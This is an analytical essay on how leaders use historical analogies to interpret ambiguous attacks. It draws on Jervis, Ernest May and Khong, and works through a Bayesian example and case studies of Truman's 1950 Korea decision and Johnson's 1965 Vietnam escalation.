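# Historical analogies and the interpretation of ambiguous attacks

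## What an analogy supplies when an attack is ambiguous

A historical analogy is an inference that because two events are alike in some respects, they are alike in others. Politicians, officials and journalists draw such analogies all the time when they talk about war and foreign policy, and they keep returning to a few events: the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war; Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941; and the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The remembered event is called the source event, and the event people use it to understand is called the present event.

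An ambiguous attack is a harmful or alarming event whose author, intent or very occurrence is uncertain when people have to decide how to respond. Examples include a warship exploding in harbour and a radar screen showing objects where there should be none. In such cases, officials have little evidence and often very little time, and an analogy with a past event supplies a culprit, a motive and an idea of what happens next. Scholars have studied this use of the past since at least the 1960s, but they still disagree about whether analogies shape leaders' decisions or only justify them afterwards.

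### The form of the argument

Let A be the source event and B the present event. The argument then runs:

1. A resembles B in respect p.
2. A also had feature q.
3. So B will have q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives essentially this form and points out that the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. One of its examples is a 1785 argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis as the earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. Sunlight has some bearing on life, but it is hard to see how having a moon does. Even a long list of similarities gives the conclusion little support unless p has something to do with q.

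In the Munich analogy, p is usually an authoritarian ruler who demands a neighbour's territory, and q is the larger war that followed when other powers gave way. The inference holds only if giving way helped cause the war in 1939 and would have the same effect now. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) makes this point about proposals that Ukraine give up land to Russia. Anyone who compares these proposals to Munich has decided that the shared features settle the outcome and that the differences do not matter, although Russia, unlike Nazi Germany, has nuclear weapons. That view is defensible, but it is much harder to defend than the simple claim that the situation is another Munich.

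The encyclopedia also reports that John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but may or may not be true of the present case. In the first hours after an ambiguous attack, nearly all of the analogy is neutral.

### Four questions, and one story that answers them

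Suppose two states are quarrelling over a border, and one night the computers that run one state's power grid fail. The cause could be an attack or a botched software update. If it was an attack, the neighbour is the obvious suspect, but a criminal gang could have done it, or a third state that benefits from the quarrel. Intent is also unclear, because intruders who came to spy can break things by accident, and a military unit can act without orders from its capital. What follows could be nothing, a ransom note or an invasion. Judgments about who caused an event and whether they meant to are called attribution.

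Whether an incident was an attack, who carried it out, who ordered it and what will follow are separate questions that need different evidence. Engineers can examine the failed machines, but their findings will not reveal what a foreign cabinet decided, and even a confession from the neighbour's hackers would not show whether its tanks are about to move. An official who thinks of Pearl Harbor, however, has an answer to all four questions at once: it was an attack, the rival state carried it out, the rival's leaders planned it, and it is the first strike in a war.

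That story is less certain than any single step in it, because every step has to be right. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the official would give each of the four answers a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are right. The whole story then has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 chance of being true, or about 24%. Someone who pictures the four answers as a single remembered scene has nothing to prompt them to multiply the chances.

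In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why evidence so often fails to correct such stories. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can form the same image on the retina of a person using one eye. Jervis wrote that such cases are rare in eyesight but common in international relations, where the facts available to a government nearly always fit more than one account of another state's intentions.

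Jervis also expected the resulting mistakes to lean in one direction, because decision makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralized and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, when the United States and Germany were in dispute over Samoa, both countries' agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. Jervis based these hypotheses on historical examples rather than a systematic count. If they are right, an analogy with a planned surprise attack pushes people further toward errors they were already inclined to make.

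In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) separates two steps: retrieval, in which a person recalls a source event, and mapping, in which the person lines it up with the present case. During mapping, people take parts of the source's pattern that are missing from the present case and project them onto it as candidate inferences. The official in the invented case infers an enemy war plan from a dark city in this way.

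The last step in Gentner's account is evaluation, which includes checking whether an inference contradicts what people already know about the present case. After an ambiguous attack, they know so little that almost any inference passes this test. Retrieval is flawed too, since laboratory studies find that people mostly recall cases that look like the present one on the surface, whether or not the underlying causes match.

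### How the source event sets the starting probability

A small calculation shows how much can hang on retrieval. All the numbers in it are invented.

Two analysts are studying the power failure. Both learn that three distant substations went down within the same minute, and both judge this twice as likely if the failure was hostile as if it was an accident. One analyst had started with a 10% probability that the failure was hostile, because about one in ten past grid failures had been. This 10% is a base rate, which is how often something is true across a class of similar events, before anyone looks at the details of the present one. The other analyst thought at once of Pearl Harbor and started at 60%.

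Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising such figures. In the notation of the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, an article about forecasting for intelligence analysts, it is

R = P × L

where P is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, and R is the revised odds. Here L is 2 for both analysts.

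| | Base rate | Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 60% |
| Prior odds (hostile : accident) | 1 : 9 | 3 : 2 |
| Revised odds, after multiplying by 2 | 2 : 9 | 6 : 2 |
| Final probability | 2/11, or 18% | 6/8, or 75% |

Both analysts handled the evidence correctly. They gave the same fact the same weight and did the same calculation, yet one now thinks an attack improbable and the other is close to recommending retaliation. They disagree only because their starting probabilities differed, and the second analyst's came from the choice of source event. To bring the first analyst up to 75%, investigators would have to find evidence 27 times as likely under an attack as under an accident, rather than twice as likely.

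Jervis's discussion of the Munich analogy gives a reason to doubt the second analyst's 60%. He argued that Hitler's career does not change the probability that a state today faces an aggressor it must meet with force, yet people who remember Hitler are quicker to see such an aggressor in ambiguous evidence. This is nearly right, but a single past case does count as one among many, and it should move a well-informed starting estimate only a little. An analogy can also legitimately inform the estimate by showing that the present event belongs to a narrower class in which hostile acts are common. If most grid failures during border disputes had turned out to be sabotage, 60% might even be too low. But to make that argument, the analyst would have to count all the cases in the class.

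The example also understates the analogy's effect on the second analyst, because it assumes that the analogy does not change how the analyst reads the evidence. Jervis thought that an inference often seems self-evident only because of what the observer already believes, so events give a belief less independent support than its holder supposes. If the analyst with Pearl Harbor in mind judges the simultaneous failures four times as likely under an attack as otherwise, the odds of an attack become 6 to 1 and the probability 86%, and the analyst may well take the rise as fresh confirmation of the analogy.

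Whether to react depends on the harm each mistake would do as well as on the probability of an attack. Jervis conceded that a government that overestimates hostility may be no better off, by its own values, if it corrects the habit, since trusting an enemy can do more harm than suspecting a friend. Suppose that ignoring a real attack would be ten times as harmful as reacting to an accident. Then the government should react whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, and both analysts should recommend reacting. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and their recommendations depend on which analogy they use. The threshold also depends on the reaction being considered, because a false alarm does much less harm if the government has only put repair crews and air defences on alert than if it has bombed a neighbour that did nothing.

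Intelligence analysts have considered using this arithmetic on real warnings. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes strategic warning as largely a matter of weighing "imminent attack" against "no imminent attack", with Pearl Harbor and the 1950 invasion of South Korea as examples. It proposes replaying past crises using only the evidence available before the outcome was known. This restriction is important because a good outcome can make poor reasoning look wise. Jervis judged that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted each new piece of information to what they already believed.

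### Which events people learn from

Because the past event shapes how a decision maker interprets the attack, it matters why that event comes to mind and not another. Jervis's article lists several influences that have nothing to do with the event at hand. These include how many similar cases the decision maker knows, how important the past event was to the country, and how deeply the decision maker was involved in it. An analogy comes more easily if it suits the person's other beliefs, and more easily still if no rival analogy is available. Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, and events then proved him right about the dictators. Jervis thought this probably made Eden readier, as prime minister in the 1950s, to see Egypt's president Nasser as another Hitler.

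Jervis reduced the list to four variables in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and Domsalla quotes them in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. An event affects a person more if they experienced it first-hand, if it happened early in their adult life or career, and if it had important consequences for them or their nation. Knowing about a wide range of other international events weakens this effect because it makes different interpretations possible.

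The historian John R. McNeill, writing for the American Historical Association (2013), observed that the "lessons of history" cited in Washington tend to come from traumatic moments, usually in war or diplomacy, within the speaker's own lifetime. Nobody there cites the lessons of Jamestown or of the Han dynasty's wars with steppe tribes, though McNeill thinks the Han wars might be as instructive as Vietnam. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, but it is what one would expect from Jervis's variables.

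None of the variables measures how well the source matches the present event. Jervis reversed the philosopher George Santayana's saying about people who forget the past, writing that those who remember it "are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Norway stayed out of the First World War and so felt confident of staying out of the Second, although vital circumstances had changed. Germany invaded in 1940, and the lesson Norwegians drew from this experience helped take their country into NATO.

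### Do analogies form decisions or justify them?

So far, this report has treated the analogy as coming before the judgment, but many scholars doubt that this is the usual order. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected the decisions of members of Congress. In their view, as quoted by David and Prémont, analogies are mostly "post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and party have already settled. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders also think with analogies, using them for specific diagnostic tasks as they reach a decision. The two works study different people. Legislators take positions in public and along party lines, so one would expect them to use analogies as justification. A president and a few advisers may behave differently in the first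 hours of a crisis.

Even private evidence of an analogy's influence is hard to interpret. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered more troops to the Persian Gulf after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. On 31 December he wrote to his five children and asked how many lives an earlier use of force against Hitler might have saved. He was writing to his children rather than to voters, so the belief was probably sincere. But Inboden (2013), in *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience*, shows that a sincere belief reveals little about how the analogy affected his decisions. The Munich analogy may have led Bush to choose war, or only to seek a broad coalition and the approval of the United Nations. It may equally have been a convenient way to rally the public, or a reason Bush found for a decision he had already made on grounds of national interest. Several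 of these could be true together.

In 2009, White House officials who doubted the case for a larger war in Afghanistan were reading a book about the folly of step-by-step escalation in Vietnam, as Brands and Suri recount in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*. The Pentagon favoured another book, whose author held that the army had learned to fight that war effectively before support at home collapsed. The two camps drew opposite lessons from the same war. The books may have persuaded them, but it seems likelier that each camp preferred the account of Vietnam that supported its existing view. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, call this reasoning in reverse, in which political actors invoke a lesson to sell a policy they are committed to for other reasons.

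An analogy chosen only to persuade can still do harm after an ambiguous attack, because listeners who accept it also accept what it implies about who attacked and why. The most useful evidence that an analogy influenced a decision is that it came up in private before the leader decided, and that the leader then chose the course it implied. Jervis believed that analogies often come before careful analysis of a situation. His example was Harry Truman, whose first thought on hearing that North Korea had invaded the South was of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. This timing suggests that the analogy was not an afterthought, but it cannot show that Truman would have acted differently without it.

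## Korea, 1950: Ernest May on Truman and the 1930s

The historian Ernest May made Truman's decision to fight for South Korea one of his main examples of how a remembered event can affect policy. In *"Lessons" of the Past*, published in 1973, the year American troops left Vietnam, he argues that beliefs about what history teaches often influence the people who make foreign policy, that these people usually use history badly, and that they could use it better if they tried. According to *History and Military Policy*, a History News Network essay that looks back on the book, the main fault May found is that statesmen refight the last war, reasoning in a straight line from recent events to the present one. His remedy begins with looking for other cases. According to one reader's summary, *Use and Misuse of History in American Foreign Policy* (2014), May held that Truman should have considered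 other precedents besides Chamberlain at Munich. May later developed a fuller method with the political scientist Richard Neustadt.

### What Washington knew

The first telegram about the invasion from the American ambassador in Seoul reached Washington at 9:26 p.m. on 24 June 1950, according to the State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea*. North Korean troops had crossed the 38th parallel, where the United States and the Soviet Union had divided the country in 1945. Within two days there was good evidence that the North had launched a real invasion. The United Nations Commission on Korea (1950) reported from Seoul on 26 June that the North was carrying out a planned, full-scale attack. Its observers had inspected the border until 48 hours before the fighting and had found the southern forces in defensive positions all along the line. Gromyko (1950), the Soviet deputy foreign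 minister, nevertheless told the American ambassador in Moscow on 29 June that the South had attacked first.

Officials in Washington still did not know whether Stalin had ordered the invasion, or whether it was the first of several.

Truman and his advisers had decided well before June that Korea was not worth an American war. *The Munich Analogy*, from American Foreign Relations, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had consistently opposed sending forces there and that Truman had twice approved their position. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described a Pacific defensive line that excluded Korea. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, notes that in 1949 Truman had approved a memorandum warning that the Soviets meant to dominate all of Korea and that this would threaten American interests. But the political scientist Alexander George,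 in *U.S. Reaction to North Korean Aggression*, compared newspaper reports from 1950 with Senate testimony from 1951 and found that the plan for an attack on the South was to take the matter to the United Nations and keep American forces out. On 30 June, five days after the invasion reached the newspapers, Truman authorized the use of American ground troops.

### Who was behind the invasion

Truman heard the news at home in Missouri and flew back to Washington on 25 June. He wrote in his memoirs that he thought of Manchuria, and also of Ethiopia and Austria, which Italy and Germany had seized later in the 1930s. He believed that each time the democracies failed to act, they encouraged the aggressors to go further. American Foreign Relations quotes his statement that "Communism was acting in Korea just as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had acted." He thought that if nobody challenged it,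 there would be a third world war.

Truman wrote "Communism" where the news was of a North Korean army, treating the invaders as part of a larger aggressor directed from Moscow. The comparison with the 1930s fitted this view into a familiar pattern but did not create it, since Washington had held the view for years. Rose traces it to a CIA report of February 1948, which said the Soviet Union controlled all North Korean planning. On 19 June 1950 the CIA described North Korea as a satellite that "exercises no independent initiative".

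The same belief had helped cause the surprise. As Rose reconstructs the reasoning, only Moscow could order an invasion, it would do so only as a prelude to world war, and it was not ready for world war, so no invasion was coming. When the invasion came, at least one of the three premises had to be wrong. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, whom George quotes, dropped the third and wrote that the Kremlin had consciously risked a world war. The CIA (1950) dropped the second, judging in its summary of 26 June that Moscow did not want a global war and had sponsored the attack because it expected no firm response. Neither the Alsops nor the CIA questioned the first premise, although nothing on the battlefield showed that it was true.

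### What would come next

The 1930s had more influence on the forecast. George found five explanations of the attack among American officials, and each implied a different future.

| Explanation | Moscow's supposed purpose | What to expect if nobody resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | To draw American forces away from a bigger blow elsewhere | Further attacks, already planned |
| Probing a soft spot | To take an easy gain | Caution, even after success |
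| Testing | To learn whether armed aggression pays | Bolder attacks and finally world war |
| Demonstration | To display Soviet strength and American weakness | Allies losing the will to resist |
| Far East strategy | To block American plans for Japan | A stronger Soviet position against Japan |

Only the "testing" explanation relied on the parallel with Hitler. The "soft spot" explanation probably came from the diplomat George Kennan, who thought that Soviet leaders advanced where resistance was weak, withdrew where it was strong, and did not let success make them reckless. Both explanations favoured a firm response, but they differed greatly on what would happen without one. Alexander George suspected that the Hitler parallel led officials to exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, and so to feel that they had less choice than they did. In a column of 3 July 1950, the journalist Walter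 Lippmann warned against treating Stalin as another Hitler, because Stalin used satellites and kept his own army out, and so could win a great deal while risking little.

There is good evidence that officials used the analogy in private during the first week. At a meeting with Truman on 25 June at Blair House, his temporary residence, Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter "stressed the analogy" with the years between the world wars, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950). Another participant told the Alsops that the invasion was like Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland. The evidence about Truman himself is weaker. His thoughts on the plane are known only from his own later account, and the official record of that evening doesn't show him mentioning the 1930s. According to the New Statesman, he did tell an aide that Korea was "the Greece of the Far East",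 referring to the aid he had given Greece against communist forces in 1947. That aid was an example of firmness that had worked without American combat troops.

Officials agreed that more attacks might come but disagreed about where. According to the State Department's record of the second Blair House meeting, on 26 June, Kennan expected a move on Formosa (Taiwan) and General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo expected one on Iran. An intelligence paper of 30 June, *The Korean Situation* (1950), added Indochina, Yugoslavia, Greece and Germany.

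Truman's government was more careful towards Moscow than the analogy alone would suggest. On 26 June Truman ordered full air and naval support for the South but no action north of the parallel, and remarked, "I don't want to go to war." In public he blamed "communism" without naming the Soviet Union. According to the US National Archives' *Teaching With Documents*, Acheson later explained that this gave the Soviets a "graceful exit", which is useful only to an opponent who is willing to back down. The government seems to have assumed that Stalin would act like Hitler if it did nothing, but to have planned its response for someone much more like the Stalin Kennan described.

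### Calculated and axiomatic policy

May explained the reversal with a distinction he had drawn in a 1962 essay. A calculated policy comes from weighing what is at stake in the particular case, what action would require and how likely it is to succeed. An axiomatic policy comes from a general rule that the policy maker already accepts, so the details of the case hardly matter. Until June 1950 the policy on Korea was calculated, and planners had judged that the country mattered too little to American security to fight for. After the invasion Truman applied the axiom that unopposed aggression leads to a greater war. Korea had not become more valuable, but the axiom made its value irrelevant to the decision. In May's words, quoted by History News Network, Truman and his advisers "discarded previous calculations because of a presumed historical maxim".

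The participants' statements fit this well. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, acknowledged to the Senate that the decision was not based on any new discovery about Korea's strategic importance. *From Korea to Vietnam* (Gurtov, 2010) reports that Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would have responded in the same way anywhere. George found in the testimony that the officials who made the first commitments did not try to calculate how large a force they would eventually need. It is hard to see how they could have weighed the costs of the war without such an estimate.

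The decision still involved calculation as well as an axiom. The earlier calculation had covered little beyond Korea's military value. The invasion also raised the question of what allies and enemies would conclude if the United States stood aside. When Defense Secretary Louis Johnson said on 26 June that the action would save the situation "even if we lose Korea", he was making a judgment about American credibility, which is a kind of calculation. Gurtov finds both calculated and axiomatic elements in the decision. May's criticism is strongest against the axiom itself, which the men at Blair House treated as established fact although it rested on a handful of cases from one decade.

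Such an axiom also gives no guidance on when to stop. After China entered the war in late 1950, the British considered a demilitarized zone just south of the Chinese border. MacArthur called the idea appeasement, and the Republican senator William Knowland said the same of any talk of a neutral zone. That December, Truman told the country that the world had learned from Munich that appeasement does not bring security. He was now defending a limited war against critics who had adopted his analogy, and in April 1951 he dismissed MacArthur.

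### What the Soviet archives showed

After Vietnam, some scholars argued that North Korea might have acted alone. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that documents from the Russian archives, which began to open in 1991, contradict this and show that the North Korean government depended completely on the Soviet Union. In 1994 South Korea published Soviet papers that President Boris Yeltsin had handed over. They showed that both Stalin and Mao had approved the attack, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*.

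The initiative, however, came from Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader. According to The Korea Times (2007), Kim complained to the Soviet ambassador on 17 January 1950 that he could not sleep for thinking about unification, and on 30 January the ambassador brought him Stalin's approval. Kim went to Moscow in April. According to the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, many scholars emphasize that Stalin consented only after Kim assured him that the South would fall within weeks, before Washington could rescue it. A rival view is that Stalin wanted to entangle the United States in a limited war in Asia. Neither version resembles Hitler's planning. In American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby describes Stalin as extremely worried about war with the United States for most of 1949. Yungblyud and Sadakov (2019), in a Russian study of how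 American intelligence assessed the Soviet role, conclude that Stalin regarded Korea as a local conflict. They write that American intelligence recorded this, while political leaders saw the start of a global communist offensive.

Truman was therefore largely right about Moscow's responsibility. Stalin approved the invasion, though it was not his idea, and Kim could hardly have gone ahead without him. If Stalin agreed because he expected a victory too quick for the Americans to prevent, that also gives some support to the idea that apparent weakness invites attack. In an article discussed by History News Network, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that deterrence weakened when the United States reduced its forces in Korea to a token presence. They place Washington's mistake before June 1950, whereas May, writing just after Vietnam, doubted the decision to fight.

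The comparison was wrong about Stalin's character and the unity of the communist side. Stalin hesitated over a war somebody else wanted, while Hitler started his own wars and took growing risks. Gurtov adds that the war was civil as well as international, fought between two Korean nationalisms in a country outsiders had divided, and that Truman's circle never discussed this. The analogy also reinforced the belief in a single command in Moscow, which soon did serious harm. On 12 October 1950 the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable that year unless Moscow decided on global war. The next day, Rose writes, the Chinese leadership decided to intervene even without Soviet military support, chiefly out of fear for its own borders and survival.

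Truman's forecast that unresisted aggression would lead to more cannot be tested, because he did resist. No other such invasion followed, but this could be because the Americans deterred Stalin or because he had planned nothing more. A ruler who backed one war because the risks looked low might well have backed another, and the CIA predicted as much on 26 June without relying on a comparison with Hitler. The further prediction of a third world war depended much more on the analogy.

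### Would Truman have intervened anyway?

Truman had many other reasons to act. Gurtov points to NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military build-up and an active response to Soviet moves, and thinks the outlook behind it virtually assured intervention. Republicans were ready to accuse Truman of being soft on communism. Japan, Taiwan and America's reputation as an ally all seemed to be in danger. The American embassy in Moscow called for military help, arguing that South Korea's defeat would damage the American position in Japan and Southeast Asia. The United Nations was also facing its first big test, and Truman told an aide that the organization had been "our idea".

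Most of the other reasons for intervening, such as Japan's closeness to Korea and Republican hostility, already existed in early June 1950, when the policy was still to keep American forces out. The invasion did put the United Nations and America's reputation at risk in a way that a threat had not. But officials had to interpret the invasion before they could see it as a test of the whole postwar order, and they did so by comparing it with the 1930s. Some of the other reasons also came from memories of that decade. The founders of the United Nations wanted to avoid the failure of the League of Nations, which had not stopped the aggressors Truman listed, and the charge of appeasement was damaging because people remembered Munich.

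The timing supports May, though not decisively. *The Uses of History in the Korean War and Vietnam War* (2014) summarizes his account as saying that Truman had probably decided on a military response before he reached Washington, and that his advisers went along with him. But the embassy and the CIA both favoured firm action for other reasons, so Truman would probably have sent some military help even if he had never thought of Manchuria. The analogy better explains why, as Gurtov found, nobody in the room questioned whether intervention was right, even though several of them doubted whether it was wise to send ground troops.

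## Vietnam, 1965: Khong on Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

By 1965 the Korean War had itself become a source of analogies. President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send an army to another Asian country with a communist north and an anti-communist south. Vietnam had been divided since 1954, when France lost its garrison at Dien Bien Phu and agreed at a conference in Geneva to withdraw. It was unclear what kind of war was under way in the South. The Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas there, might be the forward troops of a northern invasion, or one side in a civil war, with help from the North. Nobody doubted that the violence was real, except in the case of a reported attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964.

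Khong, a political scientist, studied how Johnson's government answered that question and what it did as a result. He took from Ernest May the idea that officials really do reason with analogies, and tried to specify what they use the analogies for.

### The six tasks

Khong calls his account the AE framework, short for "analogical explanation". In it, decision makers use a historical analogy for six diagnostic tasks. Three of the tasks lead to a policy: defining the situation, assessing the stakes and finding a response. The other three are assessing the possible responses' chance of success, morality and dangers. The table applies these tasks to the three analogies that Khong thinks mattered most in 1965.

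| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | The communist North is invading the South | A dictatorship is expanding by force | Nationalists are fighting a foreign army |
| Set the stakes | Very high: the region and America's word | Very high: a world war later | Limited: a painful but bearable loss |
| Suggest a response | Send troops | Refuse concessions and fight if necessary | Negotiate and leave |
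| Chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived | Good, if action comes early | Poor, since France lost |
| Morality | Right to defend a victim of aggression | Wrong to abandon a small country | Doubtful for an outside power |
| Dangers | China enters if the war goes too far | Mostly those of giving in | A long war and collapsing support at home |

Much of each column follows from its top row. If the Viet Cong are invaders, helping the South is defending a victim, and the methods that stopped an earlier invasion may work again. If they are the nationalists who beat the French, American troops are just another foreign army.

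People who used an analogy did not always accept all of its implications. George Ball, the under secretary of state, relied heavily on the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, but he told Johnson that his doubts did not come from thinking the United States was morally in the wrong.

### The options in July 1965

By the end of June, nearly 70,000 American troops were in South Vietnam. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965), the secretary of defense, gave Johnson three options: withdraw on the best terms available, hold the force at about 75,000 while the American position probably grew weaker, or expand the force substantially. McNamara favoured expansion. His memorandum of 20 July called for about 175,000 troops that year and perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President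 Johnson*. He also wanted to call up 235,000 reservists, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*.

*Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)* divides the choices more finely, into five. Johnson could bomb North Vietnam into submission with the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force. He could withdraw, or he could keep troops at the existing level and continue to lose ground. He could put the country on a war footing by calling up the reserves and declaring a state of emergency, or he could give the commanders the men they asked for without taking those steps. He chose the last option. On 28 July he announced that the force would rise to 125,000 and that more troops would follow later, but he did not call up the reserves.

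An explanation therefore has to cover why Johnson did not withdraw and why, once he had decided to fight, he rejected both options for a larger war.

### How Korea fits the choice

Khong tests each analogy with the congruence procedure. He works out which option the analogy favours and compares it with the option the president chose. An analogy explains the decision well if it also accounts for the options the president rejected.

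Munich only partly explains Johnson's choice. It was a reason not to withdraw, but someone determined not to appease a dictator could also have bombed the North heavily or mobilized the whole country. Dien Bien Phu was a reason to withdraw, which Johnson refused to do. Korea fits his choice better. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, which was a reason to send them again. But they had then driven north towards the Chinese border, China had entered the war, and it had ended in stalemate. The lesson was to fight, but to keep the war small enough that China stayed out.

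Johnson's advisers did worry about China. At the White House on 21 July, Ball spoke of a great danger that the Chinese would intervene, and Dean Rusk, now secretary of state, said he did not expect great casualties unless they did. McNamara feared that North Vietnam would see the build-up as preparation for an invasion. He and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wanted the United States to say publicly that it had no such aim. Johnson recalled that on 25 July his outside adviser Clark Clifford warned of Chinese "volunteers", China's own name for the army it had sent to Korea.

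The analogy was good on this point, because China again bordered a communist state that it did not want to lose, and an American army was again fighting nearby. The danger was also real, since China sent about 320,000 air-defence and engineering troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, though they stayed out of the ground war in the South.

Domestic politics also helps explain why Johnson kept the war limited. He was trying to get his health and anti-poverty programmes through Congress, and calling up the reserves would have started a public argument about what the war would cost. At the 21 July meeting he complained that the war was crowding his economic and health projects out of the press. Domestic politics explains the decision not to call up the reserves at least as well as the Korean analogy does. It does much less to explain why Johnson would not invade the North, which Khong's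 account explains better.

### The evidence from inside the government

Khong used declassified minutes and memoranda and interviewed a dozen former officials, including Ball, Rusk and Bundy. He also counted which analogies officials used most often between 1950 and 1966, with separate tables for public and private use. Officials used analogies freely among themselves as well as in public, which they would have had little reason to do if analogies were only a way of selling the war. The interviews are weaker evidence than the papers because they took place after everyone knew how the war had ended, and the participants had reputations to defend. Khong spoke to Ball in July 1986, more than twenty years after the decision.

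A note from the deliberations is more telling because it was not meant for voters. Khong (2021) quotes it in *Beware of Munich*: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." He presents it there as something Johnson wrote to himself, although in a 2002 article he had said that Bundy wrote it down.

In the first chapter of his book, Khong describes an exchange at the 21 July meeting. After Ball argued against sending more troops and several colleagues answered him, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war. In the Office of the Historian's version, Lodge spoke of the "similarity to our indolence at Munich".

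Korea comes up less in the notes of that meeting than Khong's argument would suggest. Ball raised it as a warning and showed Johnson a chart of how public support had fallen to about 50% as casualties mounted in the Korean War. Johnson asked whether pulling out of Vietnam would be like pulling out of Korea, where American troops were still stationed. Bundy said the two were not analogous, because Korea had a settled status quo. Nobody in the notes argues that South Vietnam could be saved because South Korea had been, even though that analogy best fits the decision. This does not refute Khong, because the notes are one aide's summary and he draws on several years of documents.

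### Ball's challenge

Ball had attacked the Korean analogy in a long memorandum of October 1964. In 1950, he wrote, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate and with troops from many allies. South Korea had a stable government and a people willing to fight, while South Vietnam had one coup after another. North Korea had sent an army of about 100,000 men across a recognized line, but South Vietnam faced an insurgency inside its own territory.

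By the summer of 1965 Ball was arguing from the French war instead. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1965), he wrote that nobody could promise victory however many hundred thousand troops the United States sent. He warned that heavy casualties would start an almost irreversible process, because the country could then not stop short of its full aims without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those aims. In his other memorandum of that summer, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, he called this the "last clear chance" to decide.

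On 21 July he asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid a big battle, as they had done with the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that they might but thought constantly harassing them would make them fight somewhere.

Johnson's government took the French parallel seriously enough to write a rebuttal. Bundy answered it point by point in a memorandum of 30 June, reproduced by Digital History as *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He argued that France had been trying to restore colonial rule, while the United States was helping at the request of successive governments in Saigon. France had also been bitterly divided at home, while 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam. Bundy concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

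The figures in Bundy's memorandum were less reassuring than its conclusion. It counted about 470,000 men on the French side, which lost, against 350,000, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. In 1965 the Americans and South Vietnamese had a better ratio of 1.6 to 1, with 320,000 men against as many as 194,000 Viet Cong. But that ratio leaves out the North Vietnamese regular army of more than 300,000 men, which the memorandum mentioned as remaining in the background. If that army had joined the war in full, the Americans and South Vietnamese would have been outnumbered by about three to two.

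Bundy also compared the French at the end of their war with the Americans near the start of theirs. France was tired and divided in 1954 after seven years of fighting, and Ball warned that the United States would end up the same way. Polls from June 1965 could not show whether he was right. The Korean casualty chart was better evidence because it showed how support changed as that war went on.

Ball lost even though Johnson gave him a hearing. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, describes how Johnson had Ball's paper in front of him that day, along with rival papers from McNamara and Rusk. On 21 July Johnson set aside part of the afternoon for Ball's case. He took up some of Ball's doubts himself, asking whether Westerners could ever win a war in Asia and how anyone could fight alongside a government that changed every month. Bundy conceded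 that a great many elements of Ball's argument were correct.

Ball could not make defeat acceptable. He proposed making demands that Saigon would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave, and he admitted that Hanoi would then control the country. Johnson asked whether the world wouldn't call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that failing to beat guerrillas would be a worse blow.

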